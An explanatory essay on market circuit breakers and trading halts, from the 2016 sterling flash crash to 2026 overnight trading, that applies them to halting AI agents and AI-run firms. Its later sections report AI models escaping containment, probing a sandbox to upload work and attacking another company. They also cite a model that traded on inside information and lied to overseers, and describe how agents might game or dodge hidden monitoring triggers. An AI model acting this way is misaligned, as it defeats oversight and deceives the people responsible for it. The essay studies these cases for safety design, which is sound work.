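Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell from about $1.26 to as low as $1.15, then quickly recovered most of the loss. Currencies trade mainly between banks and other dealers, so no single exchange could halt all trading in the pound. But futures on the pound trade on an exchange, which paused them automatically.

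Some dealers use the futures price as a guide when setting their offers in the cash market, where people exchange the currencies themselves. In a passage of its official report quoted by The Independent, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, said that a "mechanical cessation of trading on the futures exchange" and a shortage of orders on the main cash platform encouraged firms that relied on those prices to withdraw. The pause kept futures traders from dealing at a bad price, but it also deprived a much larger market, which was still open, of a source of information.

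It is uncertain how much the futures pause added to the fall. The summary of the BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) gives most weight to the time of day and to selling by dealers hedging options. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018), on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, says the pause may have reduced liquidity in the cash market but that its importance is hard to judge. Later data in the FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* showed that investment banks and other dealers had amplified the fall by leaving the market. That fits the BIS account, though dealers had reasons to leave besides the pause, and the pound was already falling when futures trading paused.

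### March 2020: a price that stayed on the screen

The E-Mini future's 5 percent overnight limit caused a related problem before the market-wide halts of March 2020, because SPY, the ETF on the same index, had no such limit. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a paper by Optiver, which makes markets in both products, examined three of these nights. While the future was at its limit, SPY kept falling, and the gap between them grew to more than 2 percent. SPY's share of trading in the two products rose from about 4 percent to 20 percent as traders who could switch to it did so. When the limit lifted at the opening, the future dropped to SPY's level each time.

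The limit therefore moved some trading elsewhere and shut out traders who could use only futures. It also left a misleading price on display, because the exchange still listed the E-Mini as open in 2020. In 2016 the currency dealers could see that the futures had stopped. Optiver complained that risk systems and pricing models could not easily detect that the E-Mini's price was no longer reliable. Optiver profits from continuous trading and has an interest in looser limits, but the jump at each opening supports its complaint. The firm proposed replacing the overnight limit with a ten-minute halt and a five-minute auction. CME instead widened the limit to 7 percent.

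### Crypto in October 2025: many venues, no common halt

Crypto exchanges trade the same coins around the clock, and no rule halts them together. Many offer futures that let traders take positions several times larger than their deposits. A trader who deposits $1,000 and holds $10,000 of bitcoin futures would lose the whole deposit if bitcoin fell 10 percent. The exchange's software closes, or liquidates, the position before that happens. Like a trading halt, a liquidation happens automatically at a preset trigger, but it adds selling to a falling market.

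On Friday 10 October 2025, shortly before 5:00 p.m. New York time, President Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. CME's bitcoin futures, which have price limits, closed for the weekend at 5:00, and the steepest fall in crypto prices came about 20 minutes later. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. This included about $10.3 billion on Hyperliquid, $4.7 billion on Bybit and $2.4 billion on Binance. The true total was probably higher, because Binance published only some of its liquidations.

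When an exchange cannot liquidate a position at a price that covers the trader's losses, it draws on an insurance fund. If the fund runs short, the exchange can close other traders' profitable positions, which is called auto-deleveraging. Hyperliquid and other exchanges did this on 10 October. Auto-deleveraging keeps the exchange solvent, but it can cause selling elsewhere. Suppose a firm owns $10 million of a coin on one exchange and has bet against the same amount on another, so that its gains and losses cancel out. If the second exchange closes the bet, the firm no longer has anything to offset its losses on the falling coin, and may have to sell it on the first.

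Binance also valued traders' deposits using prices from its own thin order book. USDe, a token meant to be worth $1, fell to about 65 cents there while staying much closer to $1 on other large venues. USDe deposits therefore appeared to have lost about a third of their value, and the software liquidated positions that would have stayed open at a more accurate price. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation and added the token's redemption price to its calculation. It said that USDe fell only after the wider market had reached its low. If so, this error cannot have started the crash, though it did add to the losses.

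A halt across all the exchanges would have been hard to arrange even with warning. The exchanges operate under different countries' laws or largely outside them, and people can also trade coins through blockchain programs that no company can simply switch off. If only the largest exchanges had stopped, their customers could not have traded there to raise the value of their deposits, while prices kept moving on the other exchanges.

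### What protects trading at night

Besides the gaps between markets, US stock halts have gaps outside regular trading hours, because regulators wrote them for the regular trading day. Private venues have offered overnight trading for years with their own protections, generally rejecting any order more than 20 percent from an earlier price. Overnight trading grew from 0.1 percent of US volume in 2021 to 0.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026).

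The overnight sessions that Nasdaq, NYSE Arca and other exchanges scheduled from 6 December 2026 leave them closed for only one hour on weekday evenings. EconoTimes' *Several U.S. Exchanges Target 23-Hour Trading From Dec. 6* (2026) reports that two smaller exchanges, MEMX and 24X, made their plans conditional on approvals and on data systems being ready. The automatic protections now depend on the hour:

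| New York time | Price bands | Automatic pause in one stock | Market-wide trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. | Fixed for the night, 20 percent or wider | No | No |
| 4:00 to 9:30 a.m. | None | No | No |
| 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. | Moving, 5 or 10 percent for most stocks above $3 | Yes | Yes |
| 4:00 to 8:00 p.m. | None | No | No |

The overnight bands end at 4:00 a.m. because many companies publish results in the hours before the opening, and the exchanges wanted prices to move freely in response. When no bands apply, investors depend on each exchange's checks on orders and its rules for cancelling clearly erroneous trades.

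The SEC order of August 2026 sets the overnight band from two prices, the day's official close and the last ordinary-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The band runs from 20 percent below the lower price to 20 percent above the higher one. If a stock closes at $100 and drops to $85 by 7:45 p.m. on bad results, its band runs from $68 to $120.

The band must also extend at least $3 either way for stocks that closed at $1 or more, which makes it much looser for cheap stocks. A stock at $5 can trade anywhere from $2 to $8, or 60 percent either way. A stock below $3 has no lower limit, because the bottom of the band would be less than zero. The 20 percent figure applies only above $15. The SEC received no public comments on the plan.

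*Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (Griffiths, 2025), a paper for the exchange MEMX, shows why a price band that stays fixed all night has to be wide. On the night before 7 April 2025, when tariff news was driving prices down, Nvidia traded between 5.3 and 10 percent below its 7:30 p.m. price. That range was fairly narrow, but a fixed band has to include prices that have moved far from their starting point. A band that moved with the price could be narrower, but it would need a steady supply of trades, and the median stock that traded overnight that spring had only about $8,500 in trades a night.

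The exchanges chose not to have automatic pauses because they expected too few orders for a proper reopening auction, according to their SEC filing. They also expected the bands to rarely matter. In data from Blue Ocean, a private overnight venue, trades came near a 20 percent limit in an average of about one security a night, and never in an S&P 500 stock. That is reassuring for ordinary nights but a poor guide to a night of very bad news when many more people can trade. The exchanges plan to replace the fixed bands with moving ones by late 2027.

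The market-wide rule has a more basic problem at night, because nobody calculates the S&P 500 then. When MEMX polled people at more than 20 trading firms and other institutions, 65 percent wanted the rule to cover all hours. Griffiths suggested that SPY could stand in for the index, but warned that it might not be liquid enough. For now, a shock at 10:00 p.m. could push futures to their 7 percent limit while SPY kept falling towards a 20 percent loss, a much larger gap than in March 2020. If the market were still that low in the morning, the market-wide halt would begin moments after the market opened.

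The longer hours also nearly changed how long the 20 percent trigger stops trading. The rule closed the market "for the remainder of the trading day", which in practice meant until 4:00 a.m. But an overnight session belongs to the next trading day, so from December the same wording would have let trading restart at 9:00 that evening. The exchange MIAX Pearl (2026) described a joint decision to write 4:00 a.m. into the rule. The exchanges wanted to keep the long break, and they doubted that large investors would be ready to trade at night. More than half of those who answered the MEMX poll preferred an even longer halt, until the opening auction.

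Like the point-based triggers of 1988, the rule would have changed without anyone deciding to change it. This time the exchanges noticed beforehand.

### June 2024: when the bands themselves were wrong

On the morning of 3 June 2024, screens showed Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares, normally worth more than $600,000 each, at $185.10. The mining company Barrick Gold and the nuclear reactor designer NuScale Power also seemed to have lost nearly all their value. Trading paused in about 40 stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

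The fault was in the central data processor that calculates the price bands for these stocks; there was no new news about Berkshire. The processor's operator said the bands had been faulty between 9:30 and 10:27 a.m., possibly because of a new software release. It fixed the problem by switching to a backup data centre that still ran the previous version. Exchanges rely on the processor for the bands, so a faulty band can let through trades it should block. A correct 5 percent band would have blocked any trade in Berkshire below roughly $590,000.

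The New York exchange cancelled all Berkshire trades made at or below $603,718.30 during about one minute that morning. But during the pause, customers of the broker Interactive Brokers had sent market orders to buy Berkshire, apparently hoping to pay the false price of about $185. When trading resumed, the price rose to almost $742,000 within two minutes, and their orders were filled as it rose. The exchange refused to cancel those trades. Interactive Brokers took over many of them for its customers and lost about $48 million.

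This fault was more serious because one processor supplies the bands for a stock to every exchange. That keeps trading from moving to an exchange with looser limits, but it also spreads any error to all of them. By contrast, the bad USDe price on Binance did harm mainly on that exchange. The usual remedy is a second, independent check. Griffiths describes the rules on cancelling trades as the backstop for missing or inaccurate bands, but they apply only after the trade. Software could act sooner by comparing each new band with the last one and holding back any that had moved implausibly far.

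Even that test would need reliable information from outside the market. Later in June 2024 the restaurant chain Chipotle split each of its shares into 50, which cut the price of each share by about 98 percent overnight without making anyone poorer. A program without data on the split would have treated the correct new price as an error.

Firms used to have the whole night to enter such changes in their systems, but trading almost around the clock leaves them less time. According to FindKnowDo's *NYSE Arca Proposes Trading-Halt Rule Change for Corporate Actions*, the exchange has proposed halting a stock before 9:00 p.m. on the night before a major corporate action takes effect and reopening it with an auction at 8:00 the next morning. It argued that one hour was too short to avoid wrong prices.

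## What would have to carry over to AI-run organisations

The processor behind the faulty price bands of June 2024 had a backup ready to take over, but a company run by AI agents may have no backup that is as easy to switch to. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a step towards a goal, takes the step with software tools, checks the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, reports that organisations already use agents to answer customers, process documents and write code, and that agents from different organisations are beginning to deal with each other. A firm whose agents also chose suppliers, signed contracts and made payments faster than its staff could review them would be acting at machine speed, as Knight Capital was on the morning of its faulty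 release.

### Five things an exchange has

Market halts depend on arrangements that traders take for granted. An exchange has

- a number that everybody agrees to watch, such as the S&P 500's fall from the previous close;
- a gateway for all activity, because the only way to trade on an exchange is to send it an order;
- the authority to close the gateway, which traders accept when they join;
- a stopped state that is safe for a while, since shareholders keep their shares during a halt;
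- a tested way to restart, the reopening auction.

Markets have trouble halting trading when they lack an index to watch, as the overnight sessions do, or a common authority, as the crypto exchanges did.

An AI-run firm can track figures such as money spent, messages sent and files deleted. Each can reveal one kind of fault, but none measures whether the agents are doing what the owners want. The S&P 500, which is used to trigger market-wide halts, comes from outside the firms that the halt restrains, while an AI-run firm's figures may come from records that its own agents write. A confused agent could therefore corrupt the measurement along with the work.

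The two obvious places for a gateway are a single system that handles all the firm's payments and the servers that run the language model. A payment gateway could stop a bad purchase but would miss an e-mail that commits the firm to buy something next month. Closing a gateway at the model's servers would stop an agent from starting anything new, because it cannot plan its next step without the model, but a program it has already launched on a rented server would keep running. If the agents can also use another company's model, they may not stop at all.

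Restarting can go wrong too. An agent halted partway through a task may have paid an invoice without recording the payment. If it resumes from its last record, it will pay again.

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common governance the agents share. One organisation may run all of them, several organisations may bring agents to a platform with agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. The five conditions get harder to meet at each step:

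| Condition | One firm's agents | Several firms on a shared platform | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number to watch | Spending and similar counts | Transaction rates on the platform | None agreed |
| Gateway | Payment system or model servers | The platform, until agents deal elsewhere | None |
| Authority to close it | Directors, unless they have handed it to the agents | The operator, as far as members have agreed | Spread over many companies and governments |
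| Safe stopped state | Depends on the firm's customers | Depends on every member's customers | Unknown |
| Tested restart | The firm can rehearse one | Members would have to rehearse together | None |

A single firm is therefore the most promising place for a halt. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* that cutting off a system locally is probably trivial, because somebody can unplug a cable, but that doing so worldwide would be almost impossible.

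### Proposals for halting a market of agents

The most detailed designs concern the middle column. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, starts from the possibility that very general abilities will first appear in a network of narrower agents that hire each other. For example, an agent producing a financial report might ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them. None of the four could do the whole job, so testing or switching off any one of them reveals little about the group.

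Tomašev and colleagues propose building the missing gateway by having agents trade inside a closed market whose links to the internet, the financial system and other infrastructure all pass through monitored channels. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. People would check consequential outputs before they affected the outside world, though Tomašev and colleagues concede that agents might produce too many for people to verify.

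Inside this market, software would track how quickly agents create new tools and watch for rapid increases in transactions between agents or one group taking an abnormal share of resources. It would respond in tiers. It could make transactions more expensive or limit how often the fastest agents can send requests and, in the worst case, pause all non-essential activity.

Suppose the agents normally make a total of 10,000 transactions a minute. The software limits every agent to twice its usual rate when the total reaches 20,000, and pauses the market when it reaches 50,000. One agent that usually makes 10 transactions a minute gets stuck in a loop and makes 15,000, which raises the total to about 25,000. The limit cuts the faulty agent to 20 a minute and doesn't affect the others, which are still at their usual rates. If the software had only one trigger, a pause at 20,000, the faulty agent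 would have caused every agent to be stopped.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a tiny tax on each interaction, modelled on proposals to tax rapid trading, though they note that it would have drawbacks. The tax would discourage agents that weigh costs, but an agent stuck in a loop would keep paying until its budget ran out, which would halt it.

Stock exchanges reopen on schedule whether or not anybody has found out why prices fell. Under the proposal, a halt in the agents' market would send the anomaly for analysis, and full operation would resume only after the anomaly had been classified and, if necessary, fixed. Knight's staff would have benefited from such a rule, because they looked for their fault while the software kept trading. But a diagnosis has no natural time limit, so everyone who relies on the market would have to plan for a stop of unknown length.

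An agent may also have delegated work to other agents before it stops. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want a reliable record of every task an agent has started or delegated, so that an overseer can stop the whole chain. They would let some automated systems order a stop too, since people may react too slowly.

Reid and colleagues propose tiered circuit breakers and mandatory delays for agents from several organisations. A delay applies before anything has gone wrong. If every payment over $10,000 waits ten minutes before it leaves the bank, a check that needs eight minutes to detect a fault, decide and act can cancel the payment at no loss. However, every honest payment also waits ten minutes, so a firm that skipped the delay could serve its customers faster. This is a version of a problem that Tomašev and colleagues raise, that safety checks can put careful agents at a disadvantage. A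 shared platform could impose the delay on all its members, which no single member could do.

Tomašev and colleagues have in mind a future market much larger than today's networks of agents. Their measures are reasonable guesses about what would precede trouble, but they aren't based on anything like the price records that helped the exchanges choose thresholds of 7, 13 and 20 percent.

### The halt that OpenAI has built

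According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. *Control Room*, also from OpenAI, describes the system, which covers the company's own research work, such as training models, testing them and processing data.

Each job sends a stream of requests to an inference engine, the software that runs the model. To stop a job, the company's monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job makes its next request, the engine finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) attributes the 35-second delay to a cache, a temporary store of permissions, and reports that OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the engine refuses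 every request until the service is back.

In OpenAI's system a lost connection stops the work, which is an improvement on the CME's manual futures halt of March 2020. Mark Nitzberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall about a similar idea, in which every data-centre chip would need a message each minute to keep operating.

Either software or people can stop a job. The monitors are AI models that examine another model's reasoning and actions. Depending on the risk they find, they can alert staff or pause the job directly, 凤凰网 reports. One automatic halt has an unusually clear trigger. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

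Less clear cases have gone to people. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described what happened when the monitors found a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The system paged the safety, security and research teams, and the company expected them to pause the job unless they could establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This rule, set in advance, puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Knight's staff had no such standing order, but people still have to carry it out, and tired or hopeful staff could fail to do so.

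The 35 seconds start after somebody or something has decided to stop the job, so they cover only the last of the three delays in the loss formula. An incident on 20 September 2026 shows how much the other steps matter. A research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

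A working 35-second halt, triggered by the alert, would have ended the run within about 16 minutes of the escape. Detection would have taken nearly all of that time, so making the halt instant would have saved little. The person who acknowledged the alert could also have ended the run more than two hours before it actually ended. OpenAI published its work on Control Room in November, after this failure, and a halt that worked in a demonstration still has to work in a real incident.

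### The pause that people decided

After the September incident, OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most capable models, most of which had nothing to do with the escape. People at the company decided on this pause, whereas a measured quantity triggers an automatic trading halt. The company later gave the dates of the pause as 20 September to 1 October.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". TechSpot adds that OpenAI planned to check its fixes and have people or programs attack them before restarting, and that it would not continue training the model that had escaped. Although a program could stop a training job, it could not have decided that a partly trained model was no longer worth finishing.

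An earlier pause followed an attack by an OpenAI agent on the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI stopped certain research work at once, then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume. It also paused one type of training for two weeks. In mid-August, many jobs were still waiting for more secure equipment, and the largest planned training run of that type was on hold. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that no training run of that type on a frontier model should continue without structured safety documents. Ideally, these would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, so its restart procedure is still far less settled than a reopening auction.

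By the five conditions, OpenAI's research is well suited to a halt. Every job needs the inference engine, which OpenAI owns, and pausing a training run delays the company's work and costs it money but doesn't leave customers stranded. However, there is no agreed number to trigger a halt. Instead, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a word or part of a word, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covered. Anyone can check afterwards whether the S&P 500 fell 7 percent, but deciding whether a model was trying to defeat a safeguard takes interpretation, so OpenAI will have both false alarms and missed cases that are hard to count.

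### Actions that outlast a halt, and systems that people need

Even a prompt halt doesn't undo earlier actions, and *Regulating AI Agents* (March 2026) raises the problem of actions that nobody can reverse. Exchanges could cancel the worst trades of the Flash Crash the same day, but nobody can undo the publication of a private medical record or recover a payment that a thief has already spent. Checks on such actions have to come beforehand, as pre-trade controls do. A mandatory delay also helps, because it leaves a few minutes to cancel an action before it takes effect.

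In December 2025, the economist Jon Danielsson raised two other objections to kill switches: other people may depend on the system, and the system may anticipate the shutdown.

The magnet effect could be stronger among agents than among traders. If a halt is triggered by price, buyers can absorb hurried selling, but if it is triggered by the number of transactions, every agent that hurries raises the count directly. Suppose 1,000 agents each make 5 transactions a minute and the market halts at 8,000 a minute. Activity rises to 6,500 for some harmless reason, and 400 agents that expect a halt each bring forward 5 purchases they had planned for later, which takes the rate to 8,500 and halts the market.

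Tomašev and colleagues would hide details of the monitoring from the agents so that they can't game it. Secrecy makes agents less likely to rush to act before a halt, but it also removes the caution that a public rule can encourage. An agent that has been through several halts may still be able to estimate the trigger, and one that splits its work between accounts may stay below a limit without knowing exactly where it is.

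Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even one that is easy to build, because a shutdown costs them money and helps their competitors. The more customers rely on a system, the more a shutdown costs, and the longer a manager may wait for better evidence before ordering one. This is a good argument for committing to the halt in advance, and also for finding out beforehand who it would hurt. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School also told Hall that a kill switch is useless to a company that has no policies on how to respond.

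A government could require the switch. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make developers of advanced AI keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their products. It was still in committee in mid-September 2026. Such a law would provide a gateway and some authority, but someone would still have to choose a trigger and make the stopped state safe.

### A purchasing firm run by agents

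Imagine a firm that buys supplies for hotels, schools and a hospital. Its AI agents choose the suppliers, place the orders and pay. The firm normally spends $3,000 a minute over a ten-hour working day, or about $450 million a year. Every payment goes through one system, which blocks any order over $20,000 and halts all buying if the firm spends more than $150,000 in ten minutes, five times the usual amount.

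One morning the suppliers' delivery notices stop arriving. The agents treat the goods as missing and keep reordering them. Spending jumps to $60,000 a minute, in orders of $5,000 that each look normal. The ten-minute total starts at $30,000 and grows by $57,000 a minute, so it crosses the trigger after about 2 minutes and 6 seconds. By then the firm has overspent by $120,000. If the halt takes another 35 seconds to work, the excess reaches about $153,000. If the firm took 45 minutes to stop the orders, as Knight did, the excess would be almost $2.6 million.

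The halt catches this fault well, and suppliers may take some of the goods back. But the halt would have missed the same fault if the agents had ordered on credit, because no money would have moved until the bills came. It would also stop the firm from buying blankets at $60,000 a minute after a flood, when its customers want it to spend fast.

Suppose the delivery notices work and the fault is in the agents' instructions. The owners want cheap supplies, and they judge the agents by the discounts they get. Suppliers notice, so they raise their list prices and offer bigger discounts. The prices the firm pays after discounts rise by 1 percent a month compared with what other buyers pay. A further rule blocks any price more than 5 percent above the firm's average for the past three months, but that average rises too, just as a stock's rolling reference price follows a slow fall. The current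 price is never more than about 2 percent above the average.

After two years the firm is paying 27 percent too much and has wasted about $120 million. Its spending has reached only $3,800 a minute, far below the trigger. Every order has been within the limits, and a halt would not have helped, because the agents would have restarted with the same instructions.

In one case, an OpenAI model that could work on one task for a long time spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, so that it could upload its work to a public site. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concluded that monitoring individual actions "no longer suffices" to follow where a long series of them is heading. The company paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

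That kind of monitoring might detect agents that keep choosing suppliers with inflated list prices. It would still need a comparison with what other buyers pay, which people have plenty of time to make. If the owners had checked every three months, they could have found the problem after wasting about $2.3 million. An independent price index would also give the firm a reference that the drift could not pull upwards.

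A halt can do its worst damage when it works as designed. Suppose the repeated orders come only from the hotels' agents, but the halt stops all buying. The hospital has enough dialysis fluid for 60 hours, a new order takes 36 hours to arrive, and its agent was about to place one. A 15-minute halt does no harm, but if the halt lasts more than 24 hours, the hospital runs out before the order arrives. If the firm takes 11 days to find the cause before restarting, as OpenAI did in September, the hospital has no fluid for ten days unless somebody orders it another way.

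The firm could give each customer a separate trigger, so that a fault in the hotels' orders stops only those orders. It could also exempt essential orders, as Tomašev and colleagues' pause on non-essential activity would. But agents under pressure to finish their work might then label everything essential, so the exemption needs its own limit. If the hospital normally spends $200 a minute, the payment system could allow at most that much during a halt, and only to suppliers that the hospital's staff had approved beforehand. Patients would still get their treatment, and a faulty agent could spend at most $288,000 a day.

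## Are automatic halts the only checks that can keep up?

The purchasing firm's safeguards included a small allowance for the hospital and a regular comparison of prices, and neither of those is a halt. The claim that only automatic halts can check a machine-speed organisation therefore needs closer examination. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Machine-speed organisations can do serious harm faster than people can deliberate.
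2. A check slower than the harm cannot prevent it.
3. Only rules that are already running are fast enough.
4. Among such rules, only halts suffice.

The first three premises show only that some automatic rule is necessary. Halts first appear in the fourth, so someone could accept the first three and still prefer another kind of rule.

### Fast trades and slow plans

An organisation that acts at machine speed may still carry out some of its plans slowly enough for people to stop them. An energy company's software might trade electricity in microseconds and also plan a $2 billion power station that takes five years to build. The company would spend about $100 million on the station between quarterly board meetings. If the station were a mistake, the directors could stop it after losing 5 percent of the money, without any automatic check.

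The exception is the moment when the company commits itself. If the software can sign the building contract, and cancelling costs $400 million, signing does $400 million of harm in a second. But a project that takes five years can wait a week for a signature, so a compulsory delay would do little harm. The important speed is how fast an organisation does things it cannot undo, which may have little to do with how fast its computers run.

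A crowd can also do harm quickly when each member is slow. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated a market in which AI agents each managed 300 shares of one stock. Each agent decided only once every four minutes, the time a published AI trading system needed for one round of reasoning, so a person could have reacted sooner. But the three language models behind the agents usually sold all the shares they managed when they read a fake headline about an SEC investigation. With 400 agents, the price fell by an average of almost 10 percent.

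Speed can make such a rush more likely to begin. In a model by Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, each investor chooses whether to run, by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. The system collapses if the share of investors who run exceeds its resilience. AI investors who run always get out in time, while people sometimes fail to. A crisis then happens whenever resilience is below this threshold:

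threshold = (c ÷ b) × [(1 − m) × p + m]

Here c is the cost of staying, b is the reward for staying if no crisis comes, m is the share of investors that are AI systems, and p is the chance that a person who tries to leave gets out. If c ÷ b is 0.5 and p is 0.6, the threshold is 0.3 with no AI investors and 0.4 when they make up half. A system with a resilience of 0.35 is therefore safe when all its investors are people but collapses once half are AI systems. The model isn't based on crisis data, but its logic applies wherever everyone gains by leaving before the others.

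The first premise is therefore true of some actions, but not of whole organisations. It holds for actions that cause or commit to serious losses within seconds or minutes, including rushes by a crowd, but not for plans that take months to carry out, however fast the software behind them.

### Penalties that arrive late

Taken literally, the second premise is true almost by definition, since a fine imposed next year cannot stop a loss today. But the prospect of a fine can prevent the loss by changing what a firm does beforehand, so the penalty need not act at machine speed.

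Suppose a firm can save $1 million by leaving out a safeguard, but doing so creates a 10 percent chance of an accident that costs other people $50 million. If the firm would have to pay for all the damage, leaving out the safeguard would cost it $5 million on average, so it is better off installing it. But if the firm owns only $8 million, it cannot lose more than that, so its average cost is $800,000 and it is better off taking the risk. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive to install the safeguard, because an insurer facing a $50 million claim would want it in place before insuring the firm.

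Deterrence also works only if somebody notices the danger. Knight Capital stood to lose far more than any fine, yet it never connected the limit that would have saved it. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that rewards and punishments have less effect on AI, which pursues only the objective it has, so supervisors have to watch both the people in charge and the system they run. They cite an experiment in which a language model was told to make profits and obey securities law. It traded on inside information, then lied about it to its overseers. A fine would still give the model's owners a reason to prevent this, but they would have to find out about it first.

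Reversing an act, as when trades are cancelled, works in fewer cases than deterrence. The second premise should therefore say that a slow check is useless only when nobody can reverse the act and those responsible either cannot pay for the harm or do not foresee it. Many accidents with new technology meet that condition, but much ordinary business does not.

### Supervisors that judge cases quickly

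Like a fixed trigger, an AI supervisor could run without people. It could also consider the circumstances of each case, as an official would, but decide much sooner. OpenAI's monitors already do this for its research jobs. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tiers of oversight for markets of AI agents. AI overseers would watch all activity, enforce basic rules and flag anything suspicious. A second set of automated systems would put temporary holds on accounts or transactions while they gathered evidence. Human experts would review only the most complex, unfamiliar or consequential cases.

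Financial regulators could use AI supervisors too. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) expect that crises which once unfolded over days or weeks will unfold in minutes or hours. They argue that waiting for a person to approve each response would be too slow and might make a crisis worse. They want the authorities to have their own AI systems, linked directly to the banks' systems.

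Through these links, an authority could ask each bank's AI how it would respond to a shock, add up the answers, report the combined effect and ask again. Suppose the authority asks what would happen if bond prices fell 5 percent. The banks' systems reply that they would sell a total of $10 billion of bonds, which would take the fall to 7 percent. At 7 percent, they would sell $14 billion, which would take it to 7.8 percent. After a few more rounds, the estimate settles at about 8.3 percent. The authority can then repeat the exercise with an offer of emergency loans and see how much the fall shrinks. The Bank of England has run a similar exercise with financial firms, but AI links could make it much faster and allow more rounds.

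In a crisis, the authority's AI could test several responses this way and carry out the best one, by itself or with a person watching. This would be far more flexible than a 7 percent trigger. But it would depend on honest answers, and a bank may fear that the authority will restrict it if it admits that it would sell.

More seriously, the supervisor may make the same mistakes as the systems it supervises. Danielsson and Uthemann expect most institutions to buy their AI from a handful of vendors and train it on similar data, which they call a "risk monoculture". Suppose a trading system and its supervisor each misjudge 10 percent of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 1 percent of cases. If the supervisor repeats half of the trading system's errors, both are wrong in 5 percent. If they run on the same model, the figure could approach 10 percent.

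Wang and Saxena showed three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, hoaxes that had moved real markets, and found that the models shared some errors but not others. All three always sold when shown a fake press release from 2000 about the technology company Emulex. DeepSeek and Gemini also nearly always sold when shown a false report hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013, while Luna nearly always held its shares and usually asked for confirmation. A supervisor based on Luna might therefore have caught the second hoax but probably not the first. But the models were acting as traders, and one told to look for hoaxes might do better.

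Gemini's answers to the 2013 hoax also support Danielsson and Uthemann's warning that AI will be least reliable in a crisis, because each crisis differs from those in its training data. When the false report named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in only 28 percent of cases and identified the hoax in most of the others. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96 percent. It seems to have relied on its memory of the original hoax and been unable to judge an unfamiliar one.

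An AI supervisor may also be too slow. If it needed four minutes of reasoning, as the trading system did, most of the simulated agents would have sold before it decided. A simple rule could first impose a short hold to give the AI time to judge, as trading halts give people time.

The third premise therefore holds with one change. The check must already be running, with authority to act, but it does not have to be a fixed rule. An AI supervisor can be appointed in advance without fixing what it will decide, which makes it harder for traders to plan around than a published trigger.

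### Limits on each trader

Several automatic checks that leave the market open challenge the fourth premise. The most familiar are pre-trade controls, such as those the Market Access Rule requires. Wang and Saxena tested a range of checks in their simulated market. The table shows the average deepest fall in price with 400 agents that behaved like DeepSeek.

| Check | After the fake headline | In a crash begun by an outside seller |
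|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 percent | 9.2 percent |
| 400 agents and no check | 9.6 percent | 17.3 percent |
| Price band and pause, as under LULD | 8.2 percent | 12.9 percent |
| Limits on each agent's holdings and losses | 3.6 percent | 9.2 percent |
| Ten-minute freeze on agents' orders after a sharp fall | 1.1 percent | 9.2 percent |
| No acting on news without a second source | 0.1 percent | 17.3 percent |

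The LULD pause did not begin in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price. The freeze worked much better because it began when the price fell within one minute by more than three times its typical movement in a calm minute. It is an automatic halt, but it stops only the agents from trading.

The second-source rule removed the agents' effect on the price after the headline without halting anything. It did not help in the outside crash, where the agents were reacting to the price. It would also fail if a second news outlet copied the first. When the rule covered only half of the agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88 percent of runs.

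The action a limit triggers matters as much as the level at which it is set. The agents in the table stopped trading once they had lost 3 percent. When the researchers had them sell their shares at that point instead, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each wave of sales pushed more agents to their limits.

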